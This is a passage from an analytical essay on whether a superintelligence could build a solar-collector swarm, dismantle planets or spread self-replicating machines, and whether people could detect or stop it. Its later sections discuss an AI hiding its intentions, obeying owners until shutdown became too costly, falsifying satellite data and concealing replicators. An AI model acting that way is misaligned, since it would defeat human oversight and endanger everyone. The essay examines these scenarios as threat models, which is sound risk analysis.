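- A tenth of the power launches material, and the rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and moving them into place takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

New collectors send power back to Mercury to launch material for more collectors. The first square kilometre supplies about 3 billion watts, and a tenth of that lifts some 33 kg a second. In five years that is about 5 million tonnes, enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole planet would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

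### How much the result depends on the assumptions

By these figures, a collector supplies enough energy to launch another like it in less than three days, so the five-year wait limits growth far more than energy does. The equation for delayed growth in a robot industry, g = r × e^(−g × L), also applies here. With r at 135 a year and a delay L of five years, the swarm grows at a rate of 0.98 a year and doubles about every eight and a half months.

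| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Time to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 5-year delay | 0.98 | 39 years |
| 1-year delay | 3.6 | 11 years |
| 10-year delay | 0.55 | 70 years |
| 5-year delay, a tenth of the launch power | 0.62 | 62 years |

Each time in the table includes the five years between the last material leaving Mercury and the last collector being in place, so the first row roughly agrees with the published 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the feedback works. The table supports this, since cutting launch power to a tenth adds only 23 years.

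Heat would limit how fast Mercury could be taken apart. The paper mentions that cooling the planet's core might be difficult, but it doesn't calculate how much heat the project would release. If nine tenths of the energy turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate it away during the last four years. Processing the material in orbit would avoid most of this heating. Launchers that were 90% efficient would still heat the surface to about 4,400 kelvin, unless the material carried the heat away by leaving the planet about 700 °C hotter than it was in the ground. Keeping the surface at 2,000 kelvin would require either launchers that were about 99% efficient or about 160 years of work.

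The plan also leaves out the mass of the machinery. In the busiest year, launchers would have to lift more than 6 trillion tonnes every second, about 20 times what human machines now move in a year. Equipment that could handle its own mass every day would weigh about 6 × 10²⁰ kg, or 0.2% of Mercury, which is small enough to spare. If it handled its own mass only once a year, it would weigh more than half as much as the planet.

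A much smaller project might be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by struts. An iron film of that thickness would weigh 8 grams per square metre, and the film for the whole swarm would use a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Armstrong, in *The far future of intelligent life*, calls taking planets apart the conservative assumption because it doesn't rely on materials that nobody has invented. It would still require very ambitious mining and launching.

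### What other engineering studies add

*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) is much more skeptical. It cites Dyson's figure that taking apart and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's total output, and raises the question of where the power would come from before the collectors exist. It estimates that construction would take much longer than 1,000 years, noting that cathedrals and the Great Wall of China took between 100 and 1,000. Starting with Mercury would largely solve the power problem, because its binding energy is about a millionth of Jupiter's. The construction times of cathedrals and the Great Wall are a poor guide to how long the work would take machines that can build more machines.

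Designs for self-replicating space industry give a better idea of the pace. In 1980 a NASA study group proposed a lunar factory that would start with about 100 tonnes of equipment and copy itself in a year, importing a few per cent of its parts from Earth, mainly electronics. If the industry kept doubling every year, it would match Mercury's mass in about 62 years. The self-replicating probe that Freitas designed in the same year weighed 500 tonnes and would need 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it would gather fuel so slowly. At that pace, matching Mercury's mass would take about 30,000 years.

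A rough calculation supports the faster figure. If industrial equipment takes 100 MJ per kilogram to make and can use 10 watts per kilogram, it uses enough energy to replace itself in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. At one watt per kilogram, this takes about three years.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes simple mirror satellites, with most of the complicated equipment on Mars, on Earth or in Earth orbit. It estimates that construction would take about 50 years and become mostly self-reliant after about ten. According to the abstract of *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm*, a version of the same study, the swarm would supply only 18.35 terawatts, the world's power use in 2019. It would have to double in size 44 times to capture all the Sun's light.

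### Keeping the collectors from colliding

A crowded swarm could destroy itself. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long collectors on random orbits would last before they started hitting one another. For a thick swarm, his formula comes to roughly

t ≈ P ÷ (2πF)

where P is the time a collector takes to orbit the Sun and F is the fraction of the sky around the Sun that the collectors cover. A complete swarm at the Earth's distance would last about two months. Once collisions began, fragments would smash other collectors and produce more fragments, and Lacki calculates that this chain reaction could take as little as two or three days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise finds that a full swarm on random orbits, left to itself, would immediately self-destruct.

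Builders would plan the orbits and steer the collectors. Lacki mainly asks whether an abandoned swarm would last long enough for astronomers to find it, so for a working swarm his result means that the collectors would need maintenance. Arranging the orbits in separate belts would help, but the planets' gravity would still disturb them, and sunlight would push some collectors more than others. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests using light pressure to hold the collectors in parallel, stacked orbits that don't cross.

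A partial swarm would be much safer, because the less of the Sun it covers, the longer it lasts before collisions. At 1% coverage, a swarm on random orbits at the Earth's distance would last about 16 years. About 0.02% of the Sun's output would supply the Earth's binding energy in a century, so even with a sparse swarm, power would be the smaller problem in dismantling the Earth.

### What a swarm would do to the Earth

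Collectors between the Earth and the Sun would block sunlight long before any machine came to dismantle the Earth. The Sun's brightness normally varies by about 0.1% over an eleven-year cycle. A swarm that covered 0.1% of the sky as seen from the Sun, and doubled every eight and a half months, would surround the Sun completely about seven years later. At 3% coverage, three and a half years before completion, the lost light would be enough to eventually cool the Earth by about 5 °C, roughly the difference between today's climate and the last ice age.

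That estimate assumes that the swarm's waste heat doesn't reach the Earth. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that radiated equally in all directions would have an outer temperature of about 630 kelvin. The Earth would then receive as much energy as it does now, so it might not freeze, but all of that energy would be infrared. The sky would be dark, and every plant outdoors would die.

If the swarm directed its heat away from the Earth, stored the energy or sent it out of the solar system, the planet would freeze. The top 100 metres of the sea would at first cool by one degree about every three weeks. Land would reach freezing point within weeks, and most of the surface water after a year or more. In the end only heat from the interior would warm the surface, keeping it at about 35 kelvin, cold enough to freeze air.

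Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but they would heat the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that only a sphere larger than the Earth's orbit could both let life persist here and stay cool enough for solar cells to work well. pv magazine takes this to mean that such a sphere would not endanger life, but Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports from the same study that large spheres would warm the Earth by 140 °C. According to the study's abstract, even the larger sphere would heat the Earth and require some way of controlling the planet's temperature, which helps to explain the conflict.

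The warming depends on the sphere's size and how much of it is filled in. By the simple heat balance, a complete black sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would warm the planet by more than 60 °C. Peters proposes a partial sphere at that distance, which would collect 4% of the Sun's output and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, equal to 40% of Mercury's mass, and would supply 1.6 × 10²⁵ watts, nearly a trillion times what humanity uses now. A superintelligence could therefore collect vast amounts of power without making the Earth uninhabitable, if it had a reason to keep the planet habitable.

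### The price of sparing the Earth's light

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 with a calculation. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is

πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest people, then had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. A superintelligence that gained nothing from a living Earth would likewise be slightly worse off for leaving a gap in its swarm, so it wouldn't leave one.

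The calculation is right for the light that lands on the Earth, but an actual gap in the collectors would lose more. The Sun is far wider than the Earth, so a gap at Mercury's distance that showed the whole Sun would have to be about 860,000 km across, and most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth. Unless other collectors further out caught that light, the loss would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, equivalent to more than $2 million of Arnault's money. Lamps near the Earth might use less energy. The loss is a small share of the Sun's output in either case, but Yudkowsky's point is that its being small doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to accept it.

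### Whether a little concern would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about humans very slightly, perhaps because it learned from human behaviour. Sparing the Earth would take so little of the Sun's output that very slight concern could be enough. One commenter noted that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. So very rich people do give away tiny fractions of their wealth, though they choose who gets it.

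Opponents reply that a superintelligence with some generosity could direct it at countless things besides keeping humans alive. It might also care about something related to humans without leaving them free or even alive, such as running simulations of parts of human minds. Defenders answer that humans wouldn't be a random choice, because they already exist and they built the first AI systems. Sparing the Earth would take relatively few resources, but that helps only if the superintelligence cares about actual people on an actual Earth, and nobody knows how to predict that from how developers train a system.

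Sparing the Earth might also slow growth at first, since early industry would have to keep its heat output low enough for people to survive. A patient system without rivals would also lose little from this. A year's delay is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the five billion years or so that the Sun has left, which is an even smaller fraction than the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

### Trade, fighting and reputation

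Some people argue that a superintelligence would rather trade with humans than destroy them, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the economic theorem behind this argument assumes that both parties exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth their feed, and people slaughtered them. Humans would be safe only if their work were worth more to the superintelligence than the land and sunlight they needed.

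A more careful version of the argument compares what an attacker would gain with what it would lose. The atoms in human bodies are easy to replace, while humans would resist and other AI systems might come to distrust the attacker. If the gain is small enough, even a small loss should prevent an attack. Opponents answer that a system with advanced molecular machines could kill everyone before anyone could fight back, so it would lose almost nothing.

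A superintelligence that took over the Earth would gain the whole planet's matter and the sunlight that reaches it, not just the atoms in human bodies. Even that gain would be trivial if it already had a large swarm of solar collectors.

A superintelligence might also show restraint out of caution. It can't be sure that it will never meet an equal, perhaps from another star, and by sparing its creators it could show that it can be trusted while giving up little. But an equal might not care how the superintelligence had treated beings too weak to bargain, since its treatment of others with something to offer would be more relevant. This reason for restraint depends on what unknown minds would think, so it is hard to give it much weight.

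### Goals that are already satisfied

A superintelligence's goals might not require that much power. One commenter gave the example of a program trained to win at the board game Hex, which doesn't hurry to finish a game it is sure of winning because a faster win earns nothing extra. A system with a similarly limited goal might stop expanding once it had a few billion watts.

Yudkowsky replies that a system with many goals would keep seeking energy if more of it always served even one of those goals slightly better. A system that wanted to do little might still build a more ambitious helper, since that could be the easiest way to get its work done. He adds that AI companies compete to sell systems that keep working on hard problems, and would consider a system a failure if it were content with a single solar panel.

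The Hex program shows that trained systems can be slack, but its goal ends with the game. If a goal never ends, such as keeping something safe forever, more resources could always make success slightly more certain. If there were many superintelligences and most held back, that would protect the Earth only if they also stopped the others from expanding.

### Whether space is the better source

A superintelligence building a swarm would have little reason to start with the Earth's matter, because matter and energy are easier to get elsewhere in space. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth's surface takes about 62 MJ, compared with 9 MJ from Mercury and almost nothing from a small asteroid. Sunlight is also nearly seven times as strong at Mercury as at the Earth.

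It might want that matter later, to use the power. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests in its online supplement that a superintelligence might build a computer powered by a whole star. A full swarm that delivered a third of the Sun's light would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. Machines using all of that power at 100 watts per kilogram would weigh 1.3 × 10²⁴ kg, about four times as much as Mercury. Venus has several times that mass, but it is nearly as hard to take apart as the Earth.

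People who expect a superintelligence to have unlimited goals reply that it would take Venus first and then the Earth. The order matters because dismantling Venus would take more than two centuries, even at 99% efficiency, if the waste heat had to radiate from a surface at 2,000 kelvin. But a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun could block the Earth's sunlight within decades.

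## Whether it could be hidden or stopped

A superintelligence could not block out the Sun or boil the sea in secret, but by the time people noticed, it might be too late to stop it. That depends on how early its preparations become visible and what defenders have ready at that moment.

### Heat as a warning sign

Since the energy machines use ends up as heat, a project that uses energy on a planetary scale must warm something that instruments can measure. Wright and colleagues, who apply this reasoning to whole galaxies, note that it assumes only that energy is conserved, the laws of thermodynamics hold, and nothing travels much faster than light. Better engineering can delay the release of heat or move it elsewhere, but can't eliminate it.

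Freitas based much of his case for defence on this. He assumed that climate scientists would notice immediately once the Earth had warmed by roughly 4 °C, which takes about 10¹⁶ watts by his formula.

He made a separate estimate for grey plankton, the machines that would multiply on the seabed. The temperature of deep water varies little, so he assumed that a difference of 1 °C across the bottom 100 metres would stand out. Heat flows through still water at a rate of

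I = K × ΔT ÷ L

where K is the water's thermal conductivity (0.5 watts per metre per kelvin), ΔT is the temperature difference and L is the thickness of the layer. The answer is 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole seabed, a tenth of what humanity uses. Machines that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds at 100 MJ per kilogram would reach that power when they weighed 20,000 tonnes. They would then have used less than a billionth of the carbon available in the sea.

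This estimate is too optimistic. Heat from the Earth's interior already enters the ocean at about 0.1 watts per square metre, 20 times Freitas's threshold. By his formula, this heat should create a temperature difference of 20 °C across the bottom 100 metres. It doesn't, because currents and turbulence carry the heat away. A billionth of the carbon is also a late stage, because only 30 more doublings would reach the total. At 1,000 seconds each, they would take about eight hours, though a lack of oxygen in deep water would probably slow the machines down.

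### What instruments can measure now

Four degrees is far too high a threshold for detecting warming today. The Earth has warmed by about 1.4 °C since the nineteenth century, and climate scientists can measure a change of 0.1 °C from one year to the next.

The most sensitive global measurement comes from the oceans. About 4,000 robotic floats drift through them, and every ten days each float measures the temperature to within a few thousandths of a degree, down to a depth of about 2,000 metres. A decade of readings gives the planet's rate of heat gain to within about 0.1 watts per square metre, or 5 × 10¹³ watts in total. That is two and a half times human energy use, and about 1/200 of the power implied by Freitas's threshold. Over a single year, the uncertainty is several times larger.

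Satellites measure the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. They track changes well, but their absolute readings are off by several watts per square metre, so scientists adjust them to agree with the floats. If hidden machines produced more and more heat, the gap between the satellite and float measurements would grow, because the oceans would gain more heat than the planet was taking in from the Sun.

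Anyone who detected a change would still have to work out its cause. The Earth's average temperature rose by more than 0.2 °C in 2023. Climate scientists noticed immediately, but long afterwards they were still arguing about how much of the rise came from El Niño, cleaner ship fuel and changes in cloud cover.

Individual hot spots are easier to interpret. Weather satellites scan a whole hemisphere in infrared every ten minutes, and other satellites can detect gas burning at a single oil field. In 2000, Freitas recommended continuous infrared surveillance from geostationary orbit. Much of that surveillance now exists, though people built it to monitor weather and fires.

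The argument that large impacts can't be subtle seems right for planetary-scale conversion, but it is much weaker for the preparations for it. Machines that kept their heat below 5 × 10¹³ watts would take about 35 years to convert all living carbon at 100 MJ per kilogram, and people would notice the missing forests long before the machines finished.

### How little time a warning might give

The cryptographer Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, asked how long defenders would have after the alarm. He calculated that heating the planet to the boiling point of water takes about 70 times as much power as heating it by 4 °C. Reaching that power would take six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes at 100 seconds each. He rounded generously, as Freitas's formula gives a little over five doublings.

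Finney also expected an attacker to spread the machines before letting them multiply, perhaps as rock-coated dust released over many months. With a trillion starting points, each would produce only about 10 kilowatts when the total reached 10¹⁶ watts. The average over the Earth's surface would be 20 watts per square metre, less than the effect of a passing cloud, so there might be no hot spots to find.

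The planet in Finney's scenario could not boil within minutes. Even if all the heat stayed in the air, 10¹⁶ watts would take more than three weeks to warm it by 4 °C, and converting all living matter would release far too little heat to bring the air to 100 °C. But the delay makes his objection stronger, because the machines would double every few minutes while the warming took weeks to show on thermometers around the world. At the power he associates with boiling, about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, plants in contact with the machines could cook in less than an hour.

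The outlook is very different for slower machines. The table shows how long they would take to go from two possible points of detection to 3.3 × 10¹⁵ watts, the power at which farming would widely fail.

| Doubling time | Detected at 1 gigawatt | Detected at 5 × 10¹³ W |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 weeks | 15 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 22 years | 6 years |

The last column makes the ocean floats look better than they are, because they need years of readings to detect a change that small. Finding a single power station early is much more useful than having a precise global average. It gives more than a year's warning of even a very fast robot industry, but only half an hour's warning of Freitas's fastest replicators.

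Another member of the mailing list had argued that existing infrared sensors could find very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring people would know the day anyone released such machines. Finney answered that enough monitoring can in principle detect anything, so the argument is little evidence of what monitoring people will actually have.

Airborne machines would leave a similarly short gap. Freitas calculated that instruments could detect this "grey dust" when it blocked about 1% of sunlight, about three and a half hours before it became dense enough to slow its own growth. Particle counters like those in chip factories might find it about ten hours earlier, but they would have to tell the machines from ordinary dust. Clean country air already contains around 20 million dust particles per cubic metre, four times the number of machines there would be at 1% blockage.

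### Killing without converting

Heat limits how fast machines can rebuild living matter, but they could kill it without rebuilding most of it. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, suggested that a replicator might use a tenth of the nearby living matter to make copies and store the rest in a "stomach" for later. It would only need to cut the stored matter into pieces too small to live. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as rebuilding under Freitas's heat limit. At 4 °C of warming, the time needed would fall from the corrected figure of three months to about nine days.

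He also proposed moving heat away from the front, into areas the machines had already consumed, and first doing the work that needs cool, wet conditions. He did not calculate how much either would help. More importantly, he suggested basing the heat limit on the least energy needed to disable life, including the energy to build the machines that do it.

Infrared monitoring would give much less warning of grey dust than of machines that consume forests. Building enough dust to stop nearly all photosynthesis would take about 2 × 10²⁰ joules, around 1/300 of the energy needed to convert the carbon in living things. The dust would also run on sunlight, so it would add little heat, although anyone could see the sky darken.

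Freitas had partly anticipated this by describing machines that multiply quietly and then attack all at once. Defenders would do much better if they acted while the machines were still multiplying, so he wanted surveillance that could find them before they produced much heat.

McCluskey doubted that early detection would be enough, because people detected AIDS, wildfires and military invasions early and still suffered great harm. He saw no obvious reason why the technology for containing a threat should improve faster than the technology for causing one. His examples develop more slowly than a replicator that copies itself in minutes, which if anything supports his point.

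### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed active shields as a defence. These networks of small machines would patrol the environment and disable dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. They would have to work automatically, since no human could respond in minutes.

Freitas calculated that about 100 billion tiny monitors, with a total volume of 0.1 cubic centimetres, could check every cell in a human body for intruders once a day. Protecting all plants, animals and other complex organisms would take about 10²¹ monitors, enough to fill a cube ten metres wide, and 10 billion watts of power. These monitors would check each cell about once a year, but they would make so many checks at once that they could find one milligram of hostile machines in a redwood tree within a tenth of a second.

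Finney thought this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world long before anyone built this technology.

Freitas suggested filtering out grey dust with a net around the Earth. A million launch sites would each send up 88 kg of machines that cannot copy themselves, carrying fibres a nanometre thick to form a mesh that sinks through the air and collects the dust. One sweep would take about 24 hours, much longer than the three and a half hours of warning, so the sky might go dark before the net finished. By then, though, the dust would be multiplying at a constant rate and the defenders could catch up. A day without sunlight would be survivable, provided the net worked and was ready in advance.

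He gave defenders three advantages. They can stockpile machines beforehand, their machines can concentrate on fighting while the attackers also have to replicate, and breaking a complex machine takes less than building one. He expressed the balance as

M_d ≥ M_r × (t ÷ τ)

where M_d is the mass of the defending machines, M_r is the mass of the replicators, t is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator, and τ is the time a replicator needs to make a copy. If t is 10 seconds and τ is 100 seconds, defenders with a tenth of the attackers' mass can hold them steady. But if the defenders arrive an hour late, they face 2³⁶ times as many replicators, or almost 70 billion times the original number. The defence has to be in place already, everywhere that the attack might start.

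Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that such a defence might be as bad as the threat. In his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he warned that a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living world. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that he replied to Freitas by calling any shield "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it." A hostile AI would also be tempted to take over a network that could enter every cell on Earth and destroy what it found there.

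In that book, Freitas and Ralph Merkle reply that banning research would mainly hold back responsible groups and leave everyone else without defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany. Their reply is a reasonable argument for studying defences, but it doesn't show that a working shield would be safe. By 2003 Joy himself accepted that development of these technologies wouldn't stop on its own, and he wanted to "give the good guys a head start."

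### The NanoShield plan

The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published a more detailed plan called NanoShield in 2006 but never carried it out. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), the foundation said the fund would pay for a theoretical study and would not pay for orbiting lasers or curtains of tiny linked robots in the near future.

Freitas sought $30,000 for the study proposed in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*. His early calculations suggested that the reactions for building diamond work very reliably at about 80 kelvin, but that several might go wrong at room temperature. One misplaced atom could ruin a part, and a microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking every step. If such errors were common enough, diamond-based replicators could not reproduce in a forest. A desktop factory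 could still build diamond by refrigerating part of its interior.

This would greatly help defenders, but the recent mechanosynthesis experiments don't test it, since they were done at 77 kelvin or below. It would also rule out only one kind of machine. A superintelligence could use more tolerant chemistry or engineered cells, or build its diamond parts in refrigerated factories and send out finished weapons that don't replicate.

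### Manufacturing without loose replicators

Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that the benefits of molecular manufacturing don't require free-roaming replicators. A factory could stay in one place and use purified chemicals, unable to live off natural resources or evolve. Its small fabricators would stop working if unplugged. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes their conclusion that governments can and should prohibit dangerous self-replicating machines.

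It also quotes a list of what grey goo would require, from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded. A single tiny machine would have to move around, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a complete set of instructions, turn random material into simple ingredients and build copies of itself from them. A factory needs only some of these abilities, so an engineer building one is very unlikely to make grey goo by accident.

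That is a good answer to the fear of accidents, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants a replicator. Phoenix and Drexler considered other weapons a bigger problem, because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. Still, if useful factories don't need free-roaming replicators, inspectors who find such a replicator have little reason to believe an innocent explanation.

### A cleverer opponent

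Freitas states that his defenders' advantages assume "technological equivalence". This assumption fails against a superintelligence, and the defenders' advantage from preparing in advance is reduced most. People can stockpile defensive machines only against threats they can imagine, and an attacker that understands those defences can design something they can't identify, which might imitate common bacteria or dust. The attacker could also falsify satellite data, though falsifying every thermometer on Earth would be much harder.

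Wrecking a complex machine would still be easier than building one, which helps weaker defenders somewhat. A primitive weapon can destroy an advanced factory if the factory's location is known and it isn't well protected. But the attacker can use the same advantage against power grids, water supplies and people.

Rival AI systems could counter the attacker if they were about as capable. A defending AI could search for hostile machines, design countermeasures and respond fast enough. How far behind it could start depends on how quickly the attacker's machines multiply. If an industry doubles every three weeks, a month's lead gives the attacker less than three times the rival's output, and the rival could still compete. If machines double every 100 seconds, the first to start could finish in hours, and a rival without defences already in place would be too late.

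The rival would also need a reason to protect people. Two systems that both wanted the Earth's matter might fight over it, or might divide the planet between them if that took fewer resources. Even a loyal defender could do serious damage in a long war. Having several superintelligences would therefore protect the living world only if at least one of them valued it and was strong enough to prevail.

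### When hiding is worthwhile

A superintelligence that people could still switch off or bomb would have good reason to hide plans they would oppose, but that reason would disappear once nobody could stop it. The spectacular changes, such as hot oceans and darkened skies, would come only after that point, so seeing them would offer little protection. Protection depends on whether people would notice what the superintelligence was doing while they could still stop it.

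One view is that people would notice a superintelligence's industrial expansion, because an industrial base takes up space and needs supplies. One gigawatt of Binder's solar film covers 25 square kilometres, and after ten doublings the film would cover an area about the size of Sardinia. Mines leave pits, smelters glow in infrared, and ships carrying millions of tonnes of ore appear in trade records. An AI without its own industry would also have to buy equipment from people or steal it. On this view, its long dependence on ordinary industry would give humans many chances to cut the power or stop deliveries.

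The opposite view is that the factories wouldn't need to be secret. People already build huge data centres and power stations, and they would probably welcome robot factories that made them rich. A superintelligence could do exactly what its owners asked until enough of the economy depended on it. Satellite images would show every building but not what the system intended to do with them. By the time its behaviour changed, people might be unable to shut it down without losing their food or electricity.

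Molecular machines would also leave much less to see. At 100 MJ per kilogram, a building using one megawatt, about as much as a small factory, could produce over 800 kg of machines a day, and its heat would not look suspicious in infrared satellite images. If someone then spread one day's production around the world and the machines doubled every 100 seconds, they would take less than an hour to reach the mass at which Freitas's heat limit begins to slow them.

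Each view could therefore be right about a different technology. A robot industry would probably be visible but might not cause alarm, whereas a small stock of molecular machines could stay hidden. If the system were unsure whether people could still stop it, it would have reason to stay quiet longer than necessary, though a rival close behind might push it to act early.

### Searching other stars for waste heat

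If civilisations or their machines have built Dyson swarms elsewhere, those swarms should also give off heat. A star whose collectors catch part of its light would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared. Astronomers have searched for such stars since the 1980s, and about 11,000 infrared spectra from the IRAS satellite yielded only a few doubtful candidates.

Wright and colleagues introduced the Ĝ survey, which looked at whole galaxies. Its 2015 results covered about 100,000 of them and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat.

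The largest detailed search of nearby stars comes from *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), based at Uppsala University. It examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates, all red dwarfs (small, cool stars). Each had extra infrared light that would fit collectors at about 100 to 275 kelvin intercepting 7% to 17% of the star's output.

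Warm dust can produce the same signal, but such large amounts of it are very rare around mature red dwarfs. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones. They found that the stars were ordinary red dwarfs with no clear signs of youth, but they still could not explain the extra infrared from most of them.

Distant galaxies now seem the most likely explanation. WISE, the satellite that supplied the infrared data, blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at one of the relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other, so a galaxy's light could be mistaken for a star's. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs emit steady radio waves strong enough to detect, yet radio surveys found sources close to three of the seven stars. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) examined one of these sources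 more closely and also found evidence of a background galaxy.

The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images, then observed two of the candidates without radio sources. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star and concluded that the galaxies produce the extra infrared. For one candidate, WISE had recorded about three times as much light at its longest wavelength as the new spectrum shows, and this difference remains unexplained. But the images leave little doubt that most of the infrared comes from the galaxies.

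Such coincidences become likely when a survey includes enough stars. Circles two arcseconds in radius around five million stars cover almost five square degrees of sky in total. If there were one or two suitable galaxies per square degree, about seven of the stars would have one behind them by chance. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that one kind of galaxy, a quasar hidden by hot dust, is common enough to explain all seven.

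*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) reports a new candidate, another dwarf star with unexplained infrared light. The signal holds up in checks of every available exposure, but WISE data can't rule out a hidden galaxy almost directly behind the star.

### How little the empty searches prove

Suppose that better observations show that none of the candidates is a swarm, and that the Hephaistos search would have detected any swarm of the kind it looked for. Finding none among five million stars would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has such a swarm. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so it could still contain about 60,000 of them.

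Smaller swarms are much harder to find. Dust around some young stars turns more than 1% of the starlight into infrared, so a swarm that caught less than that would be hard to tell from natural debris. Yet 0.02% of the Sun's output would be enough to take the Earth apart in a century, so a superintelligence could have dismantled its home planet around a nearby star without these surveys detecting the heat. Very cold collectors, or ones that sent their heat in a narrow beam away from us, could also escape detection.

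If no swarms exist, intelligent life may be extremely rare, or civilisations may die before building anything that large. Wright and colleagues warn against explanations that rely on every civilisation making the same choice, such as staying at home or limiting its energy use. A single civilisation that kept expanding could fill a galaxy in less than a billion years.

They also note that humans might be able to evolve only in a galaxy that nobody had yet taken over, so we would see an empty Milky Way even if such expansion were common elsewhere. Other galaxies are a better test, because expansion there would not have prevented us from existing. The 2015 results make it unlikely that galaxies almost completely full of Dyson swarms are common, but they provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence could build a swarm around the Sun.
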